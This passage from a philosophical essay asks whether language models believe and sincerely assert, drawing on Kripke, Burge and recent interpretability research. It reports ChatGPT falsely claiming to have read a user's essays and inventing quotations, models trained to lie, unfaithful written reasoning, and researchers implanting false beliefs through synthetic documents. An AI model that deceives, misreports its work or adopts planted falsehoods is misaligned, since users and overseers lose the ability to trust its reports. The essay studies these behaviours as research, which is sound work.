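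Williamson also rejects giving "furze" and "gorse" the meanings Penny privately attaches to them. He holds that the words after "believes that" have the reporter's meaning. If we ask how many people know that gorse has yellow flowers, "gorse" can't take its meaning from any one of them. Tancredi and Sharvit could accept this example and still say that a reporter sometimes uses the believer's meaning, as in the report that Hal believes 26 is prime.

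Philosophers usually test a theory of belief reports by asking whether it agrees with what people find it natural to say about Pierre, Penny or Mrs T. Williamson warns that a theory that fits all of these judgements may be fitting errors, as when a scientist draws a complicated curve through every point in unreliable data. If he is right, philosophers should be more careful with their examples. Stich, for instance, explained our changing verdicts about Mrs T by saying that the standard of similarity changes with the context, but one of those verdicts may be wrong.

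We can't dismiss a verdict as an error just because we dislike it. Williamson says that general scepticism about our judgements is unwarranted, and he offers a specific mechanism to predict where they will fail. His argument about Penny also assumes that synonyms are interchangeable in belief reports, which Burge denied in 1978. Someone who agrees with Burge will see our different verdicts as evidence that the reports really differ.

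The same dispute affects the neighbour's choice of words. The public account depends on our saying that Alma believes a fortnight lasts ten days, but not that she believes a period of fourteen days lasts ten days. The rule about assent gives both verdicts anyway, since she accepts the first sentence and rejects the second. If the neighbour's only reason for thinking that the reports differ is that one sounds right and the other wrong, he may just be applying the rule to a speaker it was never meant to cover.

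## Do a language model's assertions count as sincere assent?

Alma's neighbour can at least assume that she has beliefs and speaks his language, even if she misuses one word of it. Neither assumption is safe for a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. If a user asks for the capital of Spain and the chatbot answers "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the user may naturally say that the chatbot believes this. Kripke's disquotation principle supports that report only if the program is a normal speaker of English that assents sincerely and on reflection.

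Given some text, a language model calculates how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of one. To produce a statement, the program picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of human writing, adjusting its internal numbers until its probabilities closely match how the texts continue. After this stage, called pre-training, the model will continue a recipe or a quarrel as readily as it answers a question. In a second stage, called fine-tuning, people typically rate its answers for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and the developers adjust the model towards answers that would score well. The result is a fairly steady conversational character that calls itself "I".

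### Is the model playing a part?

Kripke's sincerity condition excludes acting as well as lying, and Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) think that a chatbot is always doing something like acting. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, they write that with a chatbot "it is role-play all the way down". They distinguish the simulator, which is the model together with the procedure for picking tokens, from the characters it produces. A convincingly performed character can seem to have beliefs, but they think it is inappropriate to ascribe beliefs to the chatbot itself.

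An actor who shouts "The castle is on fire!" on stage isn't sincere, because she doesn't believe it, and she could tell us so after the play. If a chatbot is only ever playing roles, it has no beliefs outside them for its statements to conflict with, so it isn't insincere in the way that a liar is. The comparison gives us a reason to doubt that the chatbot has any beliefs, but no reason to think that it is hiding them.

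If a chatbot's assertion expresses a belief, the believer could be the chatbot character, the base model, or a single instance of that model, meaning the model together with one conversation so far. Smolin and Wilder (2026) mention these three possibilities in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. If the believer is the character, the belief might be fictional. In the Sherlock Holmes stories, Watson believes that Holmes has an older brother, but no real person needs to have this belief for the stories to describe it.

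Unlike Watson, though, the character can affect things outside the story. If a chatbot playing a travel agent treats one hotel as full and books another, a real person stays in the second hotel. Shanahan and his co-authors concede that when role play has real effects, such as through email, the difference between playing an agent and being one begins to look moot. Their point is about agency, but it also applies to belief, since guiding action is a large part of what beliefs do.

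Others doubt that chatbots assert anything. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) considers the idea that a chatbot makes assertions on someone else's behalf, as a departure board does for a railway. This works less well for a chatbot, because railway staff make sure the board matches their records, while nobody at a chatbot's developer decides what it will say about a user's essay. The paper proposes instead that some chatbots are borderline cases, capable of "proto-assertion", like a child who is still learning to assert. If so, the question of whether they are sincere may have only a partial answer.

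Asserting a sentence, unlike merely reading it aloud, presents the speaker as believing it. Suppose a pupil has to read out a line from her worksheet, "The side gate is closed", and add a comment. She can say, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that," and nobody will be puzzled. If she said this to a friend who had asked about the gate, it would be absurd, even though it could be true. This is Moore's paradox, named after the British philosopher G. E. Moore.

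Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, asked 12 models whether sentences like Robin's made sense. When the models reasoned before answering, the worksheet story raised the share of "yes" answers by 53 percentage points on average. The increase was only 6 points for an ordinary sentence, so the models were not simply more lenient about anything said in a classroom.

The models' answers were less consistent about what a speaker would say. When asked to speak as someone who has evidence that p but believes the opposite, they chose only "not p". Yet when asked who might say "p, but I don't believe it", they included this person. Two groups of models mentioned Moore in their written reasoning more than 89 per cent of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers. So we can't treat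 their good verdicts about Robin as a sign of their own sincerity. But people also follow rules of conversation that they would explain badly, so the inconsistency is only weak evidence that models don't follow this rule.

### Would it say the same on reflection?

We can apply Kripke's requirement of reflection to a model by checking whether it gives the same answer when we repeat, reword or translate the question, or allow it more time to reason.

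Even repeated answers are hard to interpret, because a language model picks its tokens partly at random. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, discuss asking a model a hundred times who directed the film *Fight Club*. If 95 answers name David Fincher, we might conclude that the model is confident, and if only 40 do, that it is much less so. But the spread of answers also depends on settings that the user chooses. A low "temperature", for example, makes the most likely tokens even more likely, so a model can look confident because someone has lowered the temperature. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature at which the developers trained the model. This removes the distortion, but they think we would still need to explain why the spread of answers should show what the model believes.

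They also point out that a model can give "Yes" different probabilities after two wordings of the same question, such as "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight ..."

Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that this is less of a problem for the most capable recent models. They used 500 cases from each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked a model 16 questions, some requesting a probability and others a decision or a bet. They assumed that a single hidden number, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers, and used some answers to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. The predictions were much worse for weaker models.

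If a model called London pretty in French but denied it in English, the conflict would be harder to excuse than Pierre's. Pierre didn't know that Londres was London, but the model would probably translate "Londres" as "London" if we asked. Its answers might then reflect what French and English writers tend to say rather than two considered beliefs.

Many models now write out some reasoning before they answer, which is the closest they come to thinking a question over. Smolin and Wilder ran several continuations from the same piece of reasoning and found that the inferred beliefs changed meaningfully along the way. An answer that follows such reasoning may therefore be evidence about one instance in one conversation, but not about the model in general.

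If a chatbot retracts a claim under pressure, that is little evidence of what it would say on reflection. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe a 2025 exchange in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. When she asked whether it was reading them, it replied that it was reading "every word", and quoted lines she had never written. After she objected, it apologised and explained that it had been unable to open some of the links, falsely implying that it had read the others. Stone and Stojnić also cite research showing that chatbots often abandon correct answers when a user challenges them.

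### Do its words have their public meaning?

By everyday tests, a good chatbot is more like a normal speaker than Alma is, because it will say that a fortnight is fourteen days. But some philosophers doubt that its words mean anything.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a speaker's intentions determine what their words mean on a given occasion, and that models lack the necessary intentions. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that she has said something false, because she meant the animal. A model learns only which tokens tend to follow which, so they think nothing in it could determine which kind of bat it means. On their view, if we find its output meaningful,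 we are reading meaning into it, as we would if an ant's trail happened to spell out a sentence in the sand.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen defend the opposite view, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye illustrate with a student called Lucy. She reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. In fact, Gödel proved it. Lucy knows nothing else about Peano, but she has said something false about him, because she picked up his name from people who use it to refer to him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model can likewise refer to Peano without knowing anything true about him, because it learned from texts in which his name already had a history of use.

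Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy also defers, meaning that she intends to use the name as her source did. Kripke made this intention a condition of borrowing a name, since someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the intention must be a very slight one that most speakers couldn't put into words, and that they know of no clear argument that models lack it.

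A language model readily accepts correction, so if we go by behaviour, it seems to defer more than Alma does. But the arthritis patient defers to his doctor about what "arthritis" applies to, whereas a chatbot may accept correction just as readily from a user who is wrong. Someone who lets everybody correct her isn't deferring to the experts. If we go by history, as Mandelkern and Linzen do, the model counts as deferring, but so might a parrot that had picked up "Peano" from a mathematician. We need some further difference between the model and the parrot.

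Stone and Stojnić find the difference in how the model produces words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye had objected that a model encodes "bat" the same way whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only of the model's first step, which looks up a fixed list of numbers for each token. Later steps revise these numbers using the surrounding words. Stone and Stojnić explain how training pushes some occurrences of "racket" towards words like "tennis" and others towards words like "din". The model therefore distinguishes the two words spelled "racket", and it acquired both from people who used them with their ordinary meanings.

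On their view, a word that comes about in this way has its conventional meaning whatever the speaker intends. A quiz contestant who means to say "cats" but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae" has said something false about rats, and loses the point. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the contestant, unlike a language model, intended to speak English. But a chess program doesn't intend to play chess either, and we still count its output as moves.

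The linguistic inheritance may not cover new names. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare models to photocopiers, whose copies of a book are meaningful although the machine intends nothing. But models also produce names that nobody has used before. When Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to rename a historical figure, it wrote about a "Marion Starlight" whose life matched Robespierre's. They argued that this name could refer to him only if the model intended it to. Stone and Stojnić disagree. They think that if a friend wrote the same description while thinking of another revolutionary, Paul Barras, and misremembering Barras's life, the text would still be about Robespierre.

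Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object that a model would have turned out the same if its training texts had come from a community whose words had the same patterns but different meanings. This is a problem for the claim that models respond to meaning as such, but less so for the claim that they inherit meaning, because Burge's arthritis patient would also have been the same inside if his community had used "arthritis" differently.

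Stone and Stojnić have the stronger argument, but their conclusion doesn't make a model a normal speaker in Kripke's sense. They distinguish what a sentence means from whether the chatbot means it. The child who repeats a rhyme about fortnights also produces a meaningful sentence.

### Could it have beliefs?

Something can contain information without believing it, as a dictionary does. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) grant for the sake of argument that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask what would make some of those states beliefs. They answer that beliefs have a standard of correctness, which is truth. If you falsely believe that you are the head chef of a French restaurant, your belief is defective, but nothing is wrong with imagining that you are the chef just because you aren't.

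By this standard, a model that has only been through pre-training probably has no beliefs, because the function of its internal states is to help predict text. If many people write that we use only a tenth of our brains, a state that represents this falsehood may serve that function perfectly. Fine-tuning can change this function. When raters reward truthful answers, developers select internal states partly for helping the model answer truthfully, and Hofweber and colleagues think such states can become beliefs. Giving the model a camera might have a similar effect, as might training it on texts chosen for their accuracy.

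They acknowledge the objection that raters reward what they believe is true, which isn't always true. They answer that a similar doubt arises about people, since perception may connect us only with how things appear. But raters also reward answers for being pleasant and agreeable, and a state selected for pleasing people has a standard other than truth. The argument is strongest when raters know the facts or can look them up.

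Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes something. They would ask it whether p is the case, then add up the probabilities of all the answers that assent (A) and of all those that dissent (D). The model's degree of belief in p is A / (A + D). If assenting answers have a total probability of 0.6, dissenting answers 0.2 and evasive or irrelevant ones the remaining 0.2, the degree of belief is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75.

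This resembles the strengthened disquotation principle, with a degree of belief in place of a belief. It also has a similar weakness, since Hofweber and colleagues say it won't work for a model that can lie. Keeling and Street reject a formula of the same form because it ignores answers such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to p. Hofweber and colleagues leave these out on purpose, so that they can ask whether such expressions match the model's real confidence. That is a reasonable aim, but a model that nearly always answers "probably" would then get its score from the few occasions when it says something else.

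Keeling and Street are more cautious. They argue that when scientists attribute degrees of confidence to models, they literally mean that the models have inner states that help cause what they do. Keeling and Street think it is plausible but unproven that models have such states, and that even if they do, current methods may not measure them. Smolin and Wilder have since found that when capable models state probabilities, those probabilities predict the models' other answers fairly well. This partly answers the worry about methods, but a stated probability could predict a model's answers without corresponding to an inner state that produces them.

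Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, whom Smolin and Wilder quote, describe interpretationism as the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Like Lewis, who worked out Karl's beliefs from everything Karl did, an interpretationist doesn't have to start with what a model says about itself. On this view, Smolin and Wilder's results are direct evidence that some models have beliefs, at least about kidney disease and Werewolf, though Smolin and Wilder don't commit themselves to it.

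But another hypothesis may predict the same actions. If a model perfectly plays a doctor who believes that a patient is ill, it will say and do whatever such a doctor would. An interpretationist can reply that there is no difference between playing the part this well and having the belief. Someone who thinks there is a difference will take this reply as a reason to reject interpretationism.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make the strongest claim for chatbots. According to Stone and Stojnić, they hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that believes, wants and asserts things. They argue that we make sense of chatbots by attributing beliefs, desires and assertions to them together, and that philosophers should be slow to distrust attributions that work so well. But people who used ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned their remarks into questions by simple rules, also felt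 that they were talking to a sympathetic listener. Stone and Stojnić add that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what a chatbot's intentions would consist in. Today's models can do far more than ELIZA could, so attributing beliefs to them may be right, but our readiness to do so isn't much evidence that they have beliefs.

### "I feel tired"

Suppose a user has spent three hours revising a report with a chatbot, and it produces the sentence "I feel tired." It has no muscles and doesn't sleep, so we can assume it isn't tired in the ordinary sense. We could interpret the sentence in at least three ways.

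The model may have a false belief. On this interpretation, "tired" has its public meaning and the model believes that it is tired, much as Alma, on the public account, believes something false about fortnights. Hofweber and colleagues' argument supports this less than it supports the model's belief about Madrid. Raters can check what the capital of Spain is but not whether a model is tired, so they can only reward the answer that they find plausible or that the developers have told them to prefer. Fine-tuning therefore does little to connect such statements with the truth.

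The model may be using "tired" differently, for a condition it really is in. Perhaps "tired" is its word for the way its answers get worse as a conversation grows longer. We would then expect it to produce the sentence after long conversations but not short ones, however we phrased the question, and to stop if we removed the cause. Even if the model behaved this way, Burge could say that the word kept its public meaning, since the model learned it from people and would explain it as they do, while a defender of the idiolect account could say that the model was using it in a new way.

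Or the model may have no belief about whether it is tired. People who have worked for three hours often say that they are tired, and a model that has learned from their writing may continue the conversation as they would. Stone and Stojnić's account fits this case well, because the sentence can be meaningful and false even if nobody believes it. ChatGPT's claim to be reading every word of Guinzburg's essays was probably similar.

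Quine's maxim favors the second interpretation, since a startling falsehood probably hides a difference of language. But Quine assumed that the speaker had beliefs, and asked only whether she was more likely to be silly or misunderstood. A model may instead be repeating a human pattern of speech, which would explain the sentence without any unusual meaning. The model also uses "tired" normally when it talks about nurses or marathon runners, so any difference of language would have to be confined to what it says about itself. And a model has so many internal states that an interpreter could nearly always find one that would make the sentence true. The maxim still gives us good reason not to take "I feel tired" at face value, but it does little to justify looking for a machine's version of tiredness.

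The choice between these interpretations matters to anyone who wants to use a model's reports as evidence of what it experiences, or whether it experiences anything. When Alma says that she is tired, we infer, almost without noticing, that she believes it and that she feels tired. With a model, both inferences need support. Keeling and Street note that one can consistently credit models with degrees of belief and deny that they have any conscious experience, so even a sincere report would not settle whether a model experiences anything.

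The first step is doubtful because we can explain the report without assuming the experience. Keeling and Street call this a debunking explanation, and for this reason they set aside models' reports of their own confidence, though they allow that such reports might count as evidence in the right circumstances. The report's value as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, as in the neighbour's calculation about Alma. If the model would be just as likely to produce "I feel tired" with or without any feeling, the ratio is 1 and the sentence is not evidence either way. Nor is a denial, if the model's developers have trained it to say that it never gets tired.

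## What do tests beyond conversation show about a language model's beliefs?

If a chatbot would produce "I feel tired" whether or not it felt anything, there is little point in asking it again. But researchers can record every number a language model computes while it processes a sentence, change some of those numbers, and run it again from exactly the same starting point, which Alma's neighbour can't do with Alma.

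In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) wants to use this access to find out what a system believes and wants. His long-term goal is a "thought log", a running list of the system's attitudes and their contents. A chess program's log might record that the program aims to win, is 80 per cent confident that a certain queen move would win, and now aims to make that move. No log could be complete, because anything that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests listing only the attitudes that are active at the time, or the most significant ones.

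The project resembles Lewis's problem of working out Karl's beliefs from the physical facts about him, except that we already have nearly all the computational facts about a language model. We lack a complete theory of how to get from such facts to beliefs. Chalmers finds two main ideas in philosophers' theories. One is that a state represents what it carries information about, as a cell in the visual system represents an edge because it fires when an edge is in view. The other is that what a state represents depends on how the system uses it. The first idea works less well for abstract concepts like democracy, and the second often leaves several interpretations open, so recent theories increasingly combine the two.

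Chalmers wants the project to go ahead without waiting to learn whether machines have minds, so he allows for "generalized" attitudes. Even a thermostat can have these, since it represents the current temperature and aims at another. A thought log could then help us predict what a model will do even if we never agree on whether it has beliefs in the sense that Alma does.

### What the current methods leave out

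As a language model processes a text, it computes numbers called activations. One method uses a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe these activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder with 34 million features to the chatbot model Claude 3 Sonnet. Only about 100 of the features were active at any time. One became active in response to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When the researchers amplified this feature, Claude talked obsessively about the bridge.

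Just under half of the features seemed interpretable, though Claude itself did the interpreting. But Chalmers points out that a list of active concepts isn't a list of beliefs. If the features for the bridge and for closure are both active, the model may be representing that the bridge is closed or that it isn't. It may also be merely supposing that the bridge is closed, or have closing it as a goal. Another feature was active when the model flattered people, but someone can flatter people without having the concept of flattery.

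The reasoning that many models write before answering avoids this problem, because it already consists of sentences. Chalmers worries mainly that this reasoning is often unfaithful. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models often gave false explanations of their answers. Written reasoning may also leave out important steps. And it is more text from the model, so we still have to ask whether the model believes it.

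A probe is trained to read the answer directly from a model's activations. In 2021, Belinda Li and colleagues trained probes on a model that processed descriptions of a miniature world, and could tell from its activations whether a whole proposition, such as that a key was in a chest, was true in that world. But someone has to choose the proposition in advance and know whether it is true, so a probe can't easily discover a belief that nobody thought to look for. It is also not obvious how to build a probe for goals.

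### How to train a truth probe

Researchers have also tried to build a general probe that would detect whether a model takes a sentence to be true, whatever the sentence is about. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect statements and label them as true or false. One collection includes "The giant anteater uses walking for locomotion", which is true, and "Rome is the name of a country", which is false.
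2. Give each statement to the model and record its activations at one stage of the computation. Researchers usually record them at the end of the sentence, because the activations for earlier words can't contain information about later ones.
3. Train the probe on the recordings. It receives only the activations, not the sentence, and produces a number between 0 and 1. The researchers adjust it until the number is close to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones.
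4. Test the probe on a new subject. If they trained it on cities and companies, they might test it on animals.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt one such probe, designed by Azaria and Mitchell, for the model LLaMA 30b. The probe correctly classified 81 to 83 per cent of a set of scientific statements it had not seen in training. On negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

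A probe that ignored the word "not" would get a negation wrong whenever it got the original sentence right, so we would expect it to score about 18 per cent. The real probe seems to have partly ignored the word. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training set, but accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

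They also tested a method from Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It trains a probe on sentences paired with their negations, and requires that the probe's two outputs for each pair add up to about 1 and lie far apart. The probes met these requirements but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time. Most had just learned which sentence in each pair contained a negation.

Better training might fix that mistake, but coherence alone can't show that a probe detects truth. A probe that detected whether a sentence is both true and widely believed would look perfectly coherent too, because the probability that a sentence has this property and the probability that it doesn't add up to 1, just as they do for truth. Labels don't solve the problem either, because researchers can only label sentences whose truth is well settled, and nearly all of these are also widely believed and easy to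 check online.

Even an accurate probe may not show what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing his uncle's predictions, which are always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are the opposite of what the uncle believes.

### Four standards for a belief

A year later, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four requirements for counting an internal state as belief-like. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

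- **Accuracy.** What we read from the state should be mostly true on subjects where we expect the model to be right.
- **Coherence.** It should obey logic and probability, at least roughly, and stay the same when we reword a sentence. The model shouldn't seem to believe that the cup is to the right of the dog but not that the dog is to the left of the cup.
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the state should work for cities, numbers and other subjects.
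- **Use.** The model should rely on the state in producing its output, in the way that a thinker relies on a belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein note that their accuracy requirement is a version of the principle of charity. They considered requiring only that the model's beliefs be reasonable given its training, which would have been closer to Grandy's and Lewis's views. They chose truth because it is easier to test and because true beliefs help explain why a model performs well.

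Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state by changing that state and observing the effect on the model's answers. For example, Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether sentences such as "Paris is in France" were true, and compared its answers before and after altering the activations that seemed to encode truth. If the answers get systematically worse, the model was probably using those activations.

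The most convincing example that Chalmers discusses comes from the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the game and found that a probe could read from its activations which squares held black or white pieces. When researchers changed the activations for a black piece on a certain square to those for a white one, the network chose moves that were legal on the altered board. This is good evidence that the network has an internal state that is about that square and guides its moves. But the rules of Othello determine exactly which moves are legal on a given board, and we have no comparable rules for what a chatbot should do if it believes that Keynes was right about economics.

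Uniformity has been harder to find. Herrmann and Levinstein mention evidence from Marks and Tegmark that a model may encode truth differently even for positive and negative sentences about the same cities. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) have since tested 16 models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. They report that common probes still don't find a truth signal that carries over reliably from one setting to another, and that in some settings the probes do worse than asking the model.

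They also found that the models don't represent falsehood as simply the opposite of truth, and have a third signal for sentences that are neither true nor false as far as the model can tell. A probe that can only label sentences "true" or "false" will misclassify these sentences. So a low score from such a probe may mean that the model rejects a sentence, or only that it has no view.

### Teaching a model something false

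Researchers usually don't know exactly what a model has learned, but they can teach it something themselves. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make models believe 24 false claims. Some were plausible, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025, after the model's training data ended. Others contradicted basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

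The researchers compared three methods. The first was to write a persuasive prompt, and the second was to edit the parts of the model that seemed to store the relevant fact. For the third, synthetic document finetuning, they had another model write news articles, textbook passages and other documents as if the claim were true. They then trained the original model further on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

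Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model would apply a false claim without being asked about it directly. One claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is about 350°F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Across the 24 claims, models generally relied on the false claim in such tasks after prompting or document training, though less often when the claim was absurd. Editing mostly failed to make models rely on the claims.

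They then tested whether the models would keep the claim when challenged. They told each model that someone had just trained it on something false, and asked it to answer "according to what you actually believe". They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. The prompted models often gave up the claim, while the document-trained models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Making a model reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, had no consistent effect.

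This is some evidence against treating everything a chatbot produces as the same kind of role play. A prompted model behaves like an actor who drops the part when asked, and a document-trained model doesn't. Someone who thinks it's all role play can reply that the training has changed the character. But if the character keeps the same view in code, budgets and arguments, calling it a role explains less and less.

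The results were sometimes mixed. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as a mistake when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Schwitzgebel would probably call this an in-between state, as he does Juliet's. We can predict the model's behaviour better by describing when it relies on the law than by saying that it does or doesn't believe the law.

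### What probes found in the taught models

Slocum and colleagues also trained a truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to the false claims. For most kinds of claim, the probe usually classified the false version as true and the true version as false after either prompting or document training. It therefore did little to show which models would give up the claim under pressure and which would keep it. Perhaps the probe was detecting what a model treats as true in the current conversation, which can include claims it is only going along with.

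In a stricter test, the researchers taught a smaller model 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and added 20 that they hadn't taught it. For each of the 60 topics, they trained a probe on the other 59 to separate truths from falsehoods, including the taught ones, and then tested it on that topic. The probe identified most of the taught falsehoods as false. Among the most plausible ones, it missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

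The model may still have believed the falsehoods that the probe caught. Training on artificial documents may leave traces other than disbelief, and Slocum and colleagues found some. The probe relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seemed. The artificial documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have detected where the model learned a claim. A person can likewise remember learning something from an odd book and still believe it.

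Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to treat any claim in a marked part of its prompt as something it already knew. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on documents about thousands of false claims, each document following a prompt that contained its claim. They then tested the model on new claims and counted how often it relied on a claim without mentioning that the claim came from the prompt. On simple questions, it did this 9 per cent of the time before training, 65 per cent after training on 100 claims and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

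Sutradhar and Roger call this figure the belief rate, and by "believes" they mean only that the model behaves as if it believes. Even so, it is an odd measure of belief. If Alma's neighbour says that the shop is shut and adds that he read it on the door, we don't conclude that he doesn't believe it. The measure suits their purpose of making the model treat the claim as its own knowledge. But some of the increase may come from the model no longer naming its source.

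Sutradhar and Roger checked the result with a Jacobian lens, a tool from a 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues. The lens translates activations from the middle of the model's computation into the words they would make more likely in its output. Sutradhar and Roger counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared in the translation. In the original model, these words were much more common when the prompt contained a false claim than when it contained a true one. In the retrained model, they were about equally rare in both cases.

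This suggests that the retrained model wasn't internally labelling the claim as false while going along with it. But it gave up the claim under pressure more often than models trained on documents about that claim alone. So a model that doesn't internally label a claim as false may still believe it only weakly, or have no settled belief about it.

### Do models report their own states correctly?

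In 2025, Anthropic, which develops Claude, trained models to lie and then asked the same models whether their statements were truthful. This method of detecting lies scored 0.82 on average, where chance is 0.5. The score is the probability of ranking a randomly chosen truthful statement above a randomly chosen lie. The researchers' best technique, which scored 0.88, also consisted of asking, but with a model they had trained to be honest. They note that they had not trained the lying models to defend their lies in other contexts.

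A model that lies in one context may admit the truth in another. This is useful, but the model needn't look inward to do it. It can judge whether "Madrid is the capital of Portugal" is truthful by considering only Madrid. People usually answer "Do you believe it?" in the same way, by thinking about the subject rather than themselves.

Levinstein and Herrmann warn that a model asked about its beliefs will probably produce a reasonable answer instead of consulting a record of its internal state. Reports of confidence have the same problem. Keeling and Street quote Stephanie Lin and colleagues, who point out that a model could give well-judged probabilities by imitating a person who gives them.

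To test a model's self-knowledge, we need to know the right answer without relying on the model. Sutradhar and Roger could check their model's explanation of where it had got a claim because they had put the claim in the prompt themselves. When the original model went along with the claim, it nearly always said so. The retrained model often presented the claim as established knowledge and made up authorities to support it.

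They then rewarded the model for relying on the claim without mentioning the prompt, and it mentioned the prompt even less. The claim still came from the prompt, so the training had made the model report the claim's source less often without changing that source. They warn that training a model to do well on one of their measures makes that measure harder to trust.

We could test reports of other states in a similar way, by altering the model's activations directly and asking it whether anything has changed. We would have to ask before the model writes anything that could reveal the answer. If Claude has already mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge many times, it can infer from its own text that something is making it talk about bridges, without any access to its activations.

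### The same belief in other words

If a model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the belief should show however we ask about it. Meng and colleagues looked for where a model stores this fact. They gave the model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", corrupted its activations so that it no longer answered "Paris", and then restored the original activations layer by layer to see which ones brought the answer back. Activations in a middle layer were important.

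Researchers can adjust that layer so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advises people who want to see it to fly there. But Chalmers reports that the change seems to work in only one direction. When given "Rome has a tower called", the edited model doesn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The method also handles "cheese" and "fromage" separately, which suggests that it picks out something about the words rather than about cheese.

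The model may still have beliefs about the tower and about cheese, because the edit may have changed only one of several routes by which it reaches its answer. Similarly, when a probe fails on negations, the fault may be in the probe. LLaMA could have accurately represented whether the earth orbits the sun, but in a form that the probe didn't read.

Having two separate routes to claims about the same thing does not always count against belief either. If a model stored one set of claims about "Londres" and another about "London", we could say, as Salmon says of Pierre, that it takes one proposition in two ways. But Pierre does not realize that the two names refer to the same city, and that ignorance would not explain the separate sets in a model that can translate either name into the other.

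Consistent answers are also weaker evidence of belief than they seem, because a model that always gave the majority opinion among English writers might give the same answer however we worded the question.

### Whose meaning do the labels have?

Every truth probe that learns from labels depends on someone deciding which sentences are true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call it a flawed assumption that these labels match the model's own knowledge. Their example is "The city of Bissau is in Congo". We can label it false by checking a map, but the model may have learned that it is true, or may never have come across Bissau. If we still train the probe to output "false", it learns to reproduce our view of the sentence.

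When we label sentences true or false to train a probe, we also assume that the speaker means by them what we do. Suppose we could record the activity in Alma's brain and train a truth probe on it with a thousand ordinary sentences. She agrees with us about nearly all of them, so the probe works well. We then apply it to "A fortnight lasts ten days", and the result indicates that her brain represents the sentence as true. We now know that she wasn't lying or joking, but not what she believes about fortnights. The probe has detected a kind of inner assent, and to report its content in our words we have to assume, as her neighbour did, that her words mean what ours do.

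In Davidson's terms, a probe still measures only the combined result of belief and meaning, though it does so in a model's internal activations instead of its speech. Its output would be the same whether the model was wrong about fortnights or used the word "fortnight" differently.

Some tests rely less on this assumption, though none avoids it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained their probe with invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and labelled these sentences "neither". This label is fairly safe, because the model can't have learned anything about a place that doesn't exist. They also adjusted the probe to give a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. But "right" still means the researchers' label, so the guarantee doesn't account for differences between their view and the model's.

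Implanted claims provide better evidence because Slocum and colleagues knew what they had taught the model and tested it on tasks whose results we can interpret without relying on what the model says. An oven program that sets the temperature to 450 is about heat even if nobody asks the model what "450°F" means. They could also ask for a program for a European oven. If the model sets it to about 230 degrees Celsius, it has learned something about a temperature, not just that a certain numeral follows the word "cake".

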